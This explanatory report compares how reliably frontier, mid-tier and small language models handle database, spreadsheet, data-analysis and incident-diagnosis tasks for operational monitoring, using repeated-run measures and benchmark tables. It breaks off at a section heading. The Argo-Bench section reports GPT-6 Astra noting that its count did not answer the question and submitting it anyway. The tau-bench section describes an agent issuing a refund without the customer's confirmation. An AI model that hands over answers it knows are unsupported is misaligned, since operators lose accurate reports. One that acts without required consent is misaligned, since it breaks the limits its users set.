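# Reliability gaps between large language models on structured analytical tasks, and what they mean for monitoring

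## Monitoring tasks, kinds of model and measures of reliability

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. With access to data and tools, they can also do analytical tasks that have checkable answers, such as querying a database, finding the fault behind a system failure or deciding whether a security alert is genuine. Models differ in how often they get such tasks right and in how consistently they get the same task right when it is repeated. This consistency matters most when a model processes a stream of events and nobody checks each answer.

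Suppose an online shop runs on many small programs, called services, and an alert arrives because the share of failed requests in the shopping cart has climbed from under 2% to about 33%. A model with access to the shop's records searches the logs and finds more than a thousand lines in which the cart could not connect to the inventory service, which keeps track of stock. It then checks inventory's traffic, which has fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Inventory has logged no errors because it has received no requests that could fail. The model names inventory, not the cart, as the cause and passes the alert to an engineer. If the records had shown a harmless blip, it would have closed the alert. The fault comes from a test case in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A monitoring job adds the choice between closing the alert and escalating it.

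The diagnosis is a *structured analytical task*. It has defined inputs (logs, metrics, a list of services), several interdependent steps, and an answer that someone can compare with the known fault. Engineers call this kind of diagnosis root cause analysis, which means finding the component whose fault set off a wider failure. Alert triage means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on. A *monitoring role* is an ongoing job that involves such tasks, in which the model reads incoming data and repeatedly decides whether something needs action. The same kind of alert may come up forty times in a month, and the operator needs the model to handle it equally well each time.

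To do this work, a model needs a *harness*, the surrounding software that supplies it with data and acts on its instructions. For example, when the model writes a database query, the harness runs it and returns the rows. Many models also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before answering. Higher effort usually costs more and takes longer. A benchmark score therefore describes a particular combination of model, harness and reasoning effort, and changing any one of these can change the score.

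### Frontier, mid-tier and small models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable available at a given date, whatever its size. A *mid-tier model* is a cheaper one that scores below its developer's best on general benchmarks. A *small model* is one that can run on a single graphics processor, which usually means up to about 30 billion parameters. "Small" therefore describes hardware needs, while the other two labels describe capability and price. Researchers also draw the lines in different places. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, describes a model with 70 billion parameters as "medium-to-small". The three models that Bi and colleagues call mid-tier score from 29.9 to 45.1 on a general capability index, compared with 52.4 for the strongest model they tested.

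Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. If the developer publishes the values, the model has open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many sub-networks but run only a few of them for each piece of text. For example, Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and activates 104 billion at a time. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, while the active number largely determines how much computation each word requires.

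The public usually has neither number for closed models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, no points for information about their models, a category that includes size. Outsiders can only estimate size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) did so by asking models obscure factual questions, reasoning that a fact nobody can derive must be stored in a model's parameters. After calibration on 93 open-weight models, the estimates were accurate to within about a factor of three. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) sets lower bounds for 21 closed models, and the bound is the same for OpenAI's 4.1 and 5.4 generations. That suggests the later models improved by some means other than growth, though they could still be larger, since these are only lower bounds.

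People who say that only the "largest" models will do nearly always mean the most capable or most expensive ones. Where sizes are public, size is a poor guide to capability or price. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 office tasks (refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to software) and ran each model 20 times on every one. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for Mistral-Large-3, which has 675 billion parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, since the Mistral model ran without reasoning, but such a large gap in favour of the smaller model is hard to reconcile with parameter count being the deciding factor.

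### Scoring one run and many

The same model can give different answers to the same question, because it picks each word partly at random. Developers can turn the randomness down, which helps on simple tasks. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the gap between good and bad runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The gap shrank from 17.8 points to 2.8 at the lowest randomness setting when tasks were stated in full at the start, but stayed at around 30 points when the instructions came piece by piece over a conversation.

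Measures of reliability must also test whether models perform consistently after harmless changes of wording or format. When the same researchers rewrote instructions as bullet points without changing the content, models kept 95% of their score on average, and three of the weaker ones kept between 86% and 92%.

To measure any of this, testers run each case several times. Suppose that a model attempts each case *n* times and succeeds *c* times, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging over all cases gives three standard measures:

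- pass@1 = average of c / n
- pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first measure is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k estimates how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates how often all k do. If a model succeeds in c = 18 of n = 20 runs on a case, pass^5 is the chance that five runs drawn from those 20 were all successes, which is C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 8,568 / 15,504, or about 55%. Li and colleagues use the simpler formula (c / n)^k, which gives 59% here. It overestimates, but it can still be used to distinguish between weak models when c is smaller than k, where the exact formula gives zero.

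The right measure depends on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. Programmers adopted pass@k because automatic tests can pick the one working program out of ten. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent gets one attempt per customer. Monitoring is closer to customer service because an alert comes with no answer key. *AssetOpsBench* adopts pass^k on the grounds that repeated tries are impractical in industrial operations.

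A second pair of measures separates what a model can do from how steadily it does it. Laban and Hayashi defined *aptitude* as a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of a task, and *unreliability* as the distance between its 90th and 10th percentiles. For answers that are simply right or wrong, over a handful of runs, Bi and colleagues reduce this to counting. If s is 1 for a correct run and 0 for a wrong one:

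- aptitude A = average of max(s), the share of cases solved in at least one run
- unreliability U = average of max(s) − min(s), the share solved in some runs but not all

A − U is then the share of tasks solved every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same division into tasks that an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. A and U can rise but not fall as runs are added, because another run may produce the first success or first failure on a task, so comparing models requires the same number of runs for each.

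All of these measures assume a definition of success. Under *strict grading* an answer is right only if every required part is right. Li and colleagues write the verdict as a product of checks, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, each worth 0 or 1, so one failed check makes the verdict 0. In the shop example, a model that names inventory correctly but then closes the alert would score 0. Looser grading can pass many failures. Of almost 80,000 failed attempts in Li and colleagues' data, 81% ended cleanly after the model had changed something in the system, and would have passed a check for only those two things. Strict grading can also miss failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the rules by issuing a refund without the customer's confirmation and still pass, because their check covers only the final database and the information given to the customer.

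Scores fall further when a measure requires both fully correct answers and repeated success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) counts a task towards pass^3 only if the model gets every decision in it right on all three attempts. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% fully right on at least one of three attempts, and 31% on all three.

### Two models with the same score

Two models can each score 90% on a test but differ in how consistently they solve each case. Model A always solves the same 90% of cases and never solves the rest. Model B has a 0.9 probability of solving any case, independently on each run. Testers can distinguish the two models by running the test five times, but not by running it once.

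| Over five runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass^5 (all five right) | 90% | 59% |
| pass@5 (at least one right) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Unreliability | 0% | 41% |
| Majority vote of the five | 90% | 99.1% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general point that accuracy alone can't distinguish predictable failures from random failures that occur at the same rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) raises a similar objection to single-run scores on long tasks.

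An operator can plan for A's errors because A fails on the same cases each time. Testing identifies those cases, and if they have something in common, such as one type of fault or one log format, a simple rule can send them all to a person. A handles the rest perfectly. No such rule would work for B, because every alert carries the same one-in-ten risk of error, including alerts of a kind that B handled correctly yesterday. If B gets a particular case right in testing, that is weak evidence that it will get the same case right next time.

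Running each case several times reverses the advantage. B's mistakes are independent, so the majority answer from five runs is almost always right, and disagreement among the runs is a warning. A gives the same wrong answer all five times, and the agreement looks like confirmation. This can be the more dangerous pattern in monitoring. If the one case in ten that A gets wrong is always the same type of fault, A never catches that fault, however many times it is run. The operator can learn of the problem only through test cases with known answers or through an incident.

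Real models fall between the two. For a given pass@1 of p, average pass^k can't exceed p, as in model A, or fall below p^k, as in model B. In Li and colleagues' results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same pass@1, at 58.3% and 57.4%, but their pass^20 over 20 runs was 46.9% and 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 of the 507 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, so its result varied on about a quarter of them. Kimi-K3 failed only 31 tasks every time, but its result varied on 408, four-fifths of the test. Anyone able to check answers and try again might well prefer Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra is plainly better for unattended work, where the first answer stands, but the difference barely shows in pass@1.

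### Misses and false alarms

A monitoring model can be wrong in two directions, and pass@1 counts them alike. The *miss rate* is the share of real events that the model fails to flag, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags:

- miss rate = real events not flagged / all real events
- false alarm rate = harmless events flagged / all harmless events

Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are real. A model that flags 8 of the real ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Its overall accuracy is 89%, lower than the 90% a model would get by closing every alert unread. Evaluations have to report both rates, because a model can drive either one to zero by flagging everything or nothing. The share of flagged alerts that are real (the precision) also depends on how common real alerts are (the base rate).

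### The claim in two forms

Whether a model is reliable enough for monitoring depends on the threshold set for the task. A miss rate that is tolerable for alerts about slow web pages may be unacceptable for alerts about a break-in. People who choose models for monitoring often hear that only the largest, frontier models are reliable enough. A single cheaper or small model would refute that claim for a real monitoring task if it matched the frontier models under strict grading and over repeated runs. The claim also misleads where the frontier models fail too, because it implies that paying for the best model ensures reliability.

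The weak form, which is easier to believe, holds that reliability rises steeply with capability, so a modest drop in general ability means a large drop in reliability. Laban and Hayashi found this pattern among 15 models from 2024 and 2025 when tasks were stated in full at the outset, with the more capable models also being more consistent. When the task was revealed gradually over a conversation, the pattern largely disappeared, and all 15 models were about equally inconsistent. Li and colleagues' newer results are also mixed. Qwen3.8-27B trails GPT-6 Astra by under 7 points on pass@1 but by 36 on pass^20, as the weak form predicts. However, Claude Opus 4.6 solved far fewer tasks than Qwen3.8-27B on a single attempt (32.1% against 51.7%) but had a higher pass^20 (15.5% against 10.9%).

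Some of the steepness also follows from how pass^k is calculated. For a model whose errors are random, like model B, raising pass@1 from 80% to 90% raises pass^5 from 33% to 59%, with no change in how its errors are distributed. A steep curve of pass^k against capability is therefore not enough to show that stronger models' errors are less random. Showing that requires comparing models with similar pass@1, or checking which cases they fail and whether they fail the same ones when rerun.

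## Accuracy on databases, spreadsheets and data analysis

Monitoring often involves looking things up, such as how many requests failed in the last hour, which accounts changed, or whether this month's figure is unusual. Companies keep most of these records in databases, and programs retrieve them with queries, usually in a language called SQL. Models' high scores on the best-known tests of turning an English question into SQL are hard to interpret because the answer keys contain errors. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) report in *Argo-Bench* that the top score on one of these tests, Spider 2.0-Snow, has risen from 23.8% at its release to 96.7%. They also cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of that test's published reference queries. On BIRD, another standard test, correcting such errors moved systems by up to nine places in the ranking, so a small lead means very little.

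Some newer benchmarks avoid this problem by using data from a simulated company. Software generates every sale and payment, so the testers can take the right answers from the simulation instead of working them out from the data.

### Questions about company data

In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated seven such companies, from a music shop with 11 tables to a coffee chain with about 1,400, and wrote 256 questions about them. Answering four-fifths of the questions requires both a query and a fact from a document or glossary. For example, a memo might state that sales at the staff discount don't count as revenue.

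They tested three models. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a small open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-tier model, has open weights too, but 749 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, is a frontier model. Each answered every question three times in each of four settings:

- **Schema only:** the model sees the names of all tables and columns and writes one query, with one retry if the query fails to run.
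- **One document:** the model also gets the document that a keyword search ranks highest.
- **Search tools:** the model works in many steps, searching tables, documents and the glossary and running queries as it goes.
- **Files:** the model works in many steps on the raw files, through a command line.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The three coffee companies have 10, 100 and 1,000 operational tables, not counting copies and reports.

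| | Coffee 10 | Coffee 100 | Coffee 1,000 | Music | Bank | Logistics | Insurance | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 26B-A4B** | | | | | | | | |
| Schema only | 27.9 | 64.5 | 22.0 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 66.7 | 27.0 | 33.3 |
| One document | 43.2 | 67.7 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 49.1 | 42.3 |
| Search tools | 63.1 | 64.5 | 34.9 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Files | 59.5 | 60.2 | 23.7 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 47.8 | 47.1 |
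| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | | | | | | | | |
| Schema only | 42.3 | 73.1 | 30.6 | 14.3 | 57.7 | 77.2 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| One document | 64.9 | 75.3 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 56.2 |
| Search tools | 78.4 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 85.9 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Files | 76.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 85.7 | 91.0 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 77.7 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | | | | | | |
| Schema only | 53.2 | 77.4 | 54.3 | 15.5 | 65.4 | 82.5 | 47.8 | 54.6 |
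| One document | 83.8 | 79.6 | 68.3 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Search tools | 90.1 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| Files | 94.6 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 88.8 |

Opus leads overall in every setting. Its lead over Gemma grows from 21 points with the schema only to 32 with search tools and 42 with files, while its lead over DeepSeek changes little, at 13, 10 and 11 points. Zhang and colleagues say the gap widens for both open-weight models once they work in many steps, but in their overall averages it widens only for Gemma, the small one.

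File access widens the gap between models because their scores then depend on how well they search. On the music shop, all three models score between 14% and 17% with the schema only, because the rules they need are in documents they can't see. With files, Opus reaches 94%, DeepSeek 86% and Gemma 50%. A model has to guess which document matters, follow that document to another and notice when a query has returned something odd. In one typical failure, a model excluded the shop's test accounts, as one document required, but missed a second document that excluded a six-hour outage. At the largest company, where stale copies and summaries sit beside the authoritative tables, file access lifts Opus from 54% to 88% but Gemma only from 22% to 24%.

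Some of Gemma's deficit comes from the harness. It left 8.3% of runs unanswered when it worked with files, but only 1.2% when it used search tools, which return results ten at a time. Its accuracy was also higher with the search tools.

Some of the deficit in all three models comes from the grading. In the file setting, 56% of Opus's failed runs and 61% of DeepSeek's contained the right figures in the wrong layout, such as a name where the reference had an ID number. Counting those runs as correct raises Opus's score to 94% and DeepSeek's to 90%. Gemma could reach at most about 68%, since 61% of its failures were reasoning errors. The lenient scores are fair if an engineer reads the answer, since they would hardly notice a name in place of an ID, but not if the answer goes to a program that expects an ID and would fail without one.

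These are averages over three runs, so they don't show whether a model fails the same questions each time. One harder question suggests that it can. The task was to count the members of the coffee chain's loyalty scheme who held Bronze status on August 21. The company had reclassified its members on August 26 and overwritten the old values, but a history table kept them. In all 12 of its runs, Opus counted from the current table and got 880 instead of 826, so a majority vote would have returned the wrong number. In two of those runs it found the history table but didn't query it. The benchmark's first draft of the answer contained the same mistake, which was discovered only because the simulation had logged the reclassification.

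### A larger company and harder tasks

The gap between Opus and DeepSeek is wider on the tasks in *Argo-Bench*. Tomitsuka and colleagues simulated a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders in a year and a database of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The 210 tasks ask for forecasts, budgets, lists of fraudulent accounts to ban and data for dashboards, and the simulation scores many of them by their consequences. For example, a ban list earns credit for the fraud it prevents and loses credit for each honest customer it bans. A task counts as solved at 95 points out of 100.

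Opus 5.5 solved 34.8% of the tasks, the most of 14 models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper Anthropic model, solved 1.4%. Among the top models, price was a poor predictor of performance. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.49 a task and GPT-6 Astra $2.71, but the difference between their average scores, 49.5 and 51.8, was not statistically significant. The gaps between models also depended on the type of task. On the compliance tasks, seven models scored between 81 and 87, and Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Opus. On dashboards, Opus scored 84.6, DeepSeek 41.7 and Haiku zero. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how consistently a model would solve the same task.

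In many of the failed runs, the model competently analyzed the wrong thing. One task asked how many location reports the couriers' app sends each month. The app sends one every half hour, but when a courier is idle, the data warehouse stores only the hourly reports. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 months wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count didn't establish the number of reports sent, but submitted the count anyway.

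### Spreadsheets under strict grading

Much business data never reaches a database. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, contains 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with the complete workbook or data file it refers to. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion on an expert's list, about 11 on average. Twenty model configurations each attempted every request five times. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of its attempts, followed by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. The other 17 configurations passed 25% or less, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

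One request is for a table of a property company's tenancies whose rent discounts are about to end or whose tenants can still use a break clause, meaning a right to leave early. Nine tenancies qualify. The model Muse Spark 1.3 found the six with discounts ending and correctly gave every estimated rental value in US dollars. It missed the other three, which qualify only through a break clause and are on a separate worksheet, where a filter hides one of them. Every tenancy it listed qualified, so its precision was six out of six. The attempt still failed because one criterion requires all nine tenancies, and even a table with eight of them would not have met it.

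Although the answer contains no false statement, someone planning around the table would not know that three tenants might leave, and nothing in the table would prompt them to check. In a monitoring role, each omission like this would be a missed problem.

Strict grading also magnifies small differences between models. If a model met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently, it would meet all 11 in 40% of attempts. At 86%, it would do so in 19%. This is only a rough guide, because in practice models tend to fail several criteria together, but the gap between the best model and the median one could come from a few percentage points on each criterion.

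The scores are low partly because of how the requests were chosen. Each request was based on a workflow in which frontier models had already failed, so 38.3% is not an estimate of how often a model handles an ordinary spreadsheet request. This selection probably also narrows the gap between tiers, because it leaves out tasks that frontier models do well and weaker ones don't.

Results on public data are similar and avoid that selection, though the models are older. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 211 sets of questions about tables from government websites, and more than half of the sets contain several sub-questions. With the same supporting harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 53.4% of the individual questions right but only 38.9% of the whole sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, did marginally better on whole sets, at 39.3%. The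 best open model, Qwen3-30B, got 19.9%, and TableGPT2-7B, a small model designed for tables, got 6.6%. When Hasegawa and colleagues sorted Gemini's mistakes, the largest group (32.4%) came from conditions the question left unstated. For instance, in a table with rows for men, women and the total, models would add up all three.

### Using the tools and getting the number

Some of these failures are hard to spot because the work looks right from the outside. The model calls sensible tools in a sensible order and returns a number. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, scored the process and the result separately. Their 403 tasks ask for figures about weather, air quality, crops or floods, and the models have 77 tools for fetching data, running simulations and calculating. The tool-use score, out of 100, compares a model's calls with a verified reference workflow: whether it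 chose the right tools, gave them the right inputs and used them in the right order. The answer score is the percentage of requested values that are correct. A number counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance:

|predicted value − true value| ≤ max(absolute tolerance, relative tolerance × |true value|, minimum tolerance)

| Model | Tool use | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 22.9 |
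| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 41.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.2 | 1.2 |

Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scores about half as high as the best model on tool use and almost never gets the correct numerical answer. Gemma and GPT-5.5 are three points apart on tool use, yet GPT-5.5 gets nearly six times as many answers right. Across the benchmark, tool use correlates positively but weakly with the numerical score, at 0.36 for choosing the right tools and 0.19 for giving them the right inputs.

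A wrong input can go unnoticed because the tool still runs. If a model requests rainfall for the wrong region or month, it gets a valid figure that answers a different question. Wrong inputs appeared in 70% to 97% of failed tasks, depending on the model. In 97% of the small model's failed tasks, the answer was missing or in the wrong format, which scores zero regardless of what the model had worked out, so its score of 1.2 may understate the quality of its analysis. Sonnet 4.6 had far fewer problems with tool choice and order, but its answers still fell outside the tolerance in 85% of its failed tasks.

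For anyone supervising a monitoring model, this means that a tidy log of tool calls is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

### The spread between runs

These benchmarks give little information about how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same analysis. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) included that variation in the score. Exploratory data analysis means searching data for an explanation without being told where to look. The data came from a simulated supply chain in which some producers had shipped poor batches of certain goods. No column recorded quality, so a model had to infer from falling sales and changing orders which producers had shipped poor batches of which goods.

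The score for a run is the number of pairs correctly named, divided by the number of pairs that are either guilty or named. If four pairs are guilty and a model names three of them plus an innocent one, it scores 3/5, or 0.6. Fifteen configurations of eight model families each did the analysis 20 times, five times under each of four conditions. For each condition the researchers took the mean score *m* and the coefficient of variation *CV* (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and combined them:

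utility = m × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

A spread of 10% of the mean lowers the score by about a quarter, and a spread of 50% lowers it by about 70%. The constants in this discount come from psychological research on how people weigh losses, not from measurements of what an inconsistent analyst costs a business, so the utilities are best read as one possible ranking.

| Configuration | Mean score | CV | Utility |
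|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, high | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, extra-high | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The raw spreads matter more than the formula. GPT-5.4 mini has a slightly higher mean than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its results vary nearly twice as much in relative terms, so a user who ran it once would have little idea whether they had got a good run or a bad one. GPT-5.2 has a higher mean than Gemini 3.1 Pro but lower utility, again because its results vary more. Some configurations produced perfect runs, so ambiguous data can't explain the variation. Łabędzki and colleagues think most models find a workable strategy in some runs but not in others.

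GPT-5.4's large lead over the other models looks like good evidence for the frontier claim, but it had that lead only at higher reasoning effort. At low effort its mean was 0.37, below Haiku's. The estimates of spread are rough because each condition had only five runs, and the study covers a single business problem. Its models are also older than those in *SynthCorp* and *Argo-Bench*.

### Where small models keep up

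Small models do better when the software around them (the harness) breaks the work into narrow pieces. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 4 E4B, a model far smaller than the Gemma in *SynthCorp*, inside BlendSQL, a program that combines database queries with calls to a language model. This pairing matched or beat the average of four other systems running Gemini 2.5 Flash on 57% of queries, at a total cost of $0.58 instead of $226.64. On one group of queries it scored 0.85 against 0.70. The result is evidence against the idea that database work always needs an expensive model, but it doesn't show that a small model equals the frontier, because the comparison was with a cheap model from 2025 and the software also differed. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) argues that the harness caused some of the failures attributed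 in earlier tests to small models' lack of ability.

Size matters even less when the task is only to write data in a given format. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on producing or converting 18 formats. Most scored above 90% at writing common ones such as JSON, CSV and YAML, which programs use to exchange data and settings. Overall, GPT-4o came first with 76.0, and Qwen3-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 67.0. Scores differed more on less common formats such as TOML, another format for settings, on which the open models averaged 8.6%.

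These scores are more lenient than they sound. For text formats, a fifth of the score depends on whether a program can read the output, and the rest depends on the share of required elements present. The University of Waterloo's *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times*, a news release about the study, presents an average score of about 75 as an error rate, but an average of partial marks can't show how many outputs contained a mistake. A correctly formatted record can also contain a wrong value, as the *TerraBench* results show.

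### Which tasks need a frontier model

Suppose we call a model dependable if it is right nine times out of ten on average. That is a lenient standard for unattended work, because it doesn't measure whether the model gets the same cases right every time.

**Only the frontier is dependable.** No task here fits this description. Exploratory analysis comes closest, with GPT-5.4 at 0.87 and the next configuration at 0.65, but even GPT-5.4 falls short of the bar. On questions about company data, Opus also misses the bar, at 88.8%, if the layout of the answers counts. If layout is ignored, Opus scores 94%, the much cheaper DeepSeek reaches 90%, and Gemma stays at 68% or below, so the gap is between the small model and the other two rather than between the frontier and the rest.

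**All tiers do well.** Writing common data formats is the only task in this group. Most models, including small ones, score above 90%. These scores come from older models and include partial credit.

**No model is dependable.** Most of the tasks fall into this group:

- **Professional workbooks:** 38.3% for the best configuration and 19.3% for the median.
- **Work on a large company's data:** 34.8% for the best model and 1.4% for the weakest.
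- **Earth-science figures:** 22.9% for the best model and 1.2% for Qwen3.5-9B.
- **Whole question sets on government data:** 39.3% for the best model and 19.9% for the best open one.

Stronger models usually do much better on these tasks, often by a factor of two or more. An operator who pays for the best model gets fewer wrong answers but still has to check its output.

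## Accuracy in diagnosing computer system failures

A model diagnosing a website failure has less to go on than one answering a question about last month's sales, which roughly specifies what to look up. The alert gives only the period in which something went wrong, and any one of perhaps hundreds of components could have started it. The model has to choose what to examine, and the most obvious symptoms often appear several components away from the fault.

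### The data and the diagnosis

Many web services run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across machines and restarts them when they crash. Kubernetes calls each running copy of a program a pod and each machine a node. Someone diagnosing a failure has up to four kinds of data:

- **Metrics:** numbers over time, such as memory use, requests per minute or the share of requests that fail.
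- **Traces:** records that follow one request from service to service, with the duration and outcome of each call.
- **Logs:** lines of text that programs write as they run.
- **Events:** Kubernetes' own records, for example of a restart or of a pod that found no machine to run on.

One incident can produce millions of rows of this data, so some researchers first reduce it to a list of alerts. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) kept error messages and rare log lines, and flagged a metric whenever it was more than three standard deviations from its mean.

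A full diagnosis identifies the component at fault, the kind of fault, and the path by which the fault spread to where users noticed it. Riddell and colleagues ask models for all three. Many benchmarks score only the component, which is easier to check but also easier to guess.

### Ninety failures and three harnesses

Bi and colleagues assembled a benchmark called RCAtlas from eight public datasets containing 2,359 recorded failures. They screened 542 and rejected 194, most often because the system was behaving abnormally before the fault (69 cases) or the data showed no sign of the fault (56). From the 348 that passed, they chose 90. The faulty component is a service in 59 of these, a pod in 20 and a node in 11. Someone picking a component at random would be right about 3.5% of the time on a typical case.

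A model ranks up to five suspects, and the main score is the share of cases in which the first suspect is a true root cause. If the answer key names a service, naming one of that service's pods also counts. A case scores zero if the model doesn't answer within an hour.

Bi and colleagues ran the models in three simple harnesses:

- **One-shot:** a program picks out the metrics, log lines and events that changed, and the model gives its answer in a single call.
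- **SQL agent:** the model writes its own database queries over the raw data, one after another.
- **Codex:** the model works inside OpenAI's coding agent, where it writes and runs its own analysis code.

They compared these with five published diagnosis agents, whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance, and with statistical methods that use no language model.

### Tracing a refused connection

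The online-shop fault, in which the cart failed because inventory had stopped answering, is one of the 90 cases. In Kubernetes, a service has a fixed address that forwards requests to whichever pods carry the right labels. Here inventory's address matched no pods, so every call to it failed at the door. GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-ranked model in the study, solved the case with the SQL agent in 31 queries:

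1. It listed the tables and read what they contained.
2. It counted failed calls by service and found that the cart was failing.
3. It searched the logs for error words and found 1,291 lines recording refused connections from the cart to inventory.
4. It looked up inventory's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to 109 in the first half-minute of the fault, and then to none.
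5. It read inventory's own logs and checked where inventory sits among the other services.
6. It named inventory.

At step 2, the cart service appears to be the cause, and a model that stopped there would misdiagnose a failure that began elsewhere. The log search points to the next service, inventory. The traffic figures confirm this only if the lack of recorded traffic from inventory is treated as evidence. With Codex, Luna also compared timestamps and found that inventory was still serving requests at 01:59:22 and that the cart's connections failed from 01:59:23.

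Several other methods missed the fault. One published agent matched the incident to a standard procedure that had no step for reading logs, and identified the cart service as the cause. Another followed the chain of calls from the website's front page, inspecting the calls each service received. It also stopped at the cart service, because a service that receives no calls does not appear in such a search. NSigma, a statistical method that looks for unusually large rises in metrics, ranked inventory's request count 372nd out of 373. Both agents also ran on Luna, so the model's ability can't explain the difference in results.

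The same pattern holds across the benchmark. Averaged over the three cheaper models, the simple harnesses got 65% to 77% of cases right, the published agents 16% to 53%, and the statistical methods 6% to 39%. Bi and colleagues note that they haven't proved the fixed steps cause the lower scores, because they did not remove those steps from an agent and rerun it.

### Accuracy by model

The capability index in this table is the general index Bi and colleagues use to rank the models. The other columns show the percentage of cases in which the first suspect was correct.

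| Model | Capability index | One-shot | SQL agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 71.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46.3 | 57.8 | 64.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.8 | 74.4 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.4 | 82.2 | – | 86.7 |

Excluding MiMo, the models fall into two tiers. Luna and Haiku score between 60% and 71%, while DeepSeek, Sol and Astra score between 74% and 87%. Bi and colleagues compared pairs of models in the same harness and found significant differences in 12 of the 13 pairs from different tiers, but in only one of the nine pairs within a tier. Accuracy therefore jumps somewhere between an index of 34.5 and 45.1 and then changes little.

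MiMo's capability index puts it in the upper tier, but it performs like a lower-tier model. This is partly because it finished only 69 to 86 of the 90 cases, depending on the harness. An operator waiting for a diagnosis would count the unfinished cases as failures too, and a general capability score does not predict them.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score matters most for the frontier claim. With Codex, this open-weight model got 77 cases right, against 78 for GPT-6 Astra. It is cheap but not small, and Bi and colleagues tested no model with a published size that would fit on a single graphics processor. They also lacked the budget to test several leading models, including Anthropic's Fable and Opus and Google's Argon. One of those might have scored clearly above the upper tier.

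### Repeated runs, reasoning effort and cost

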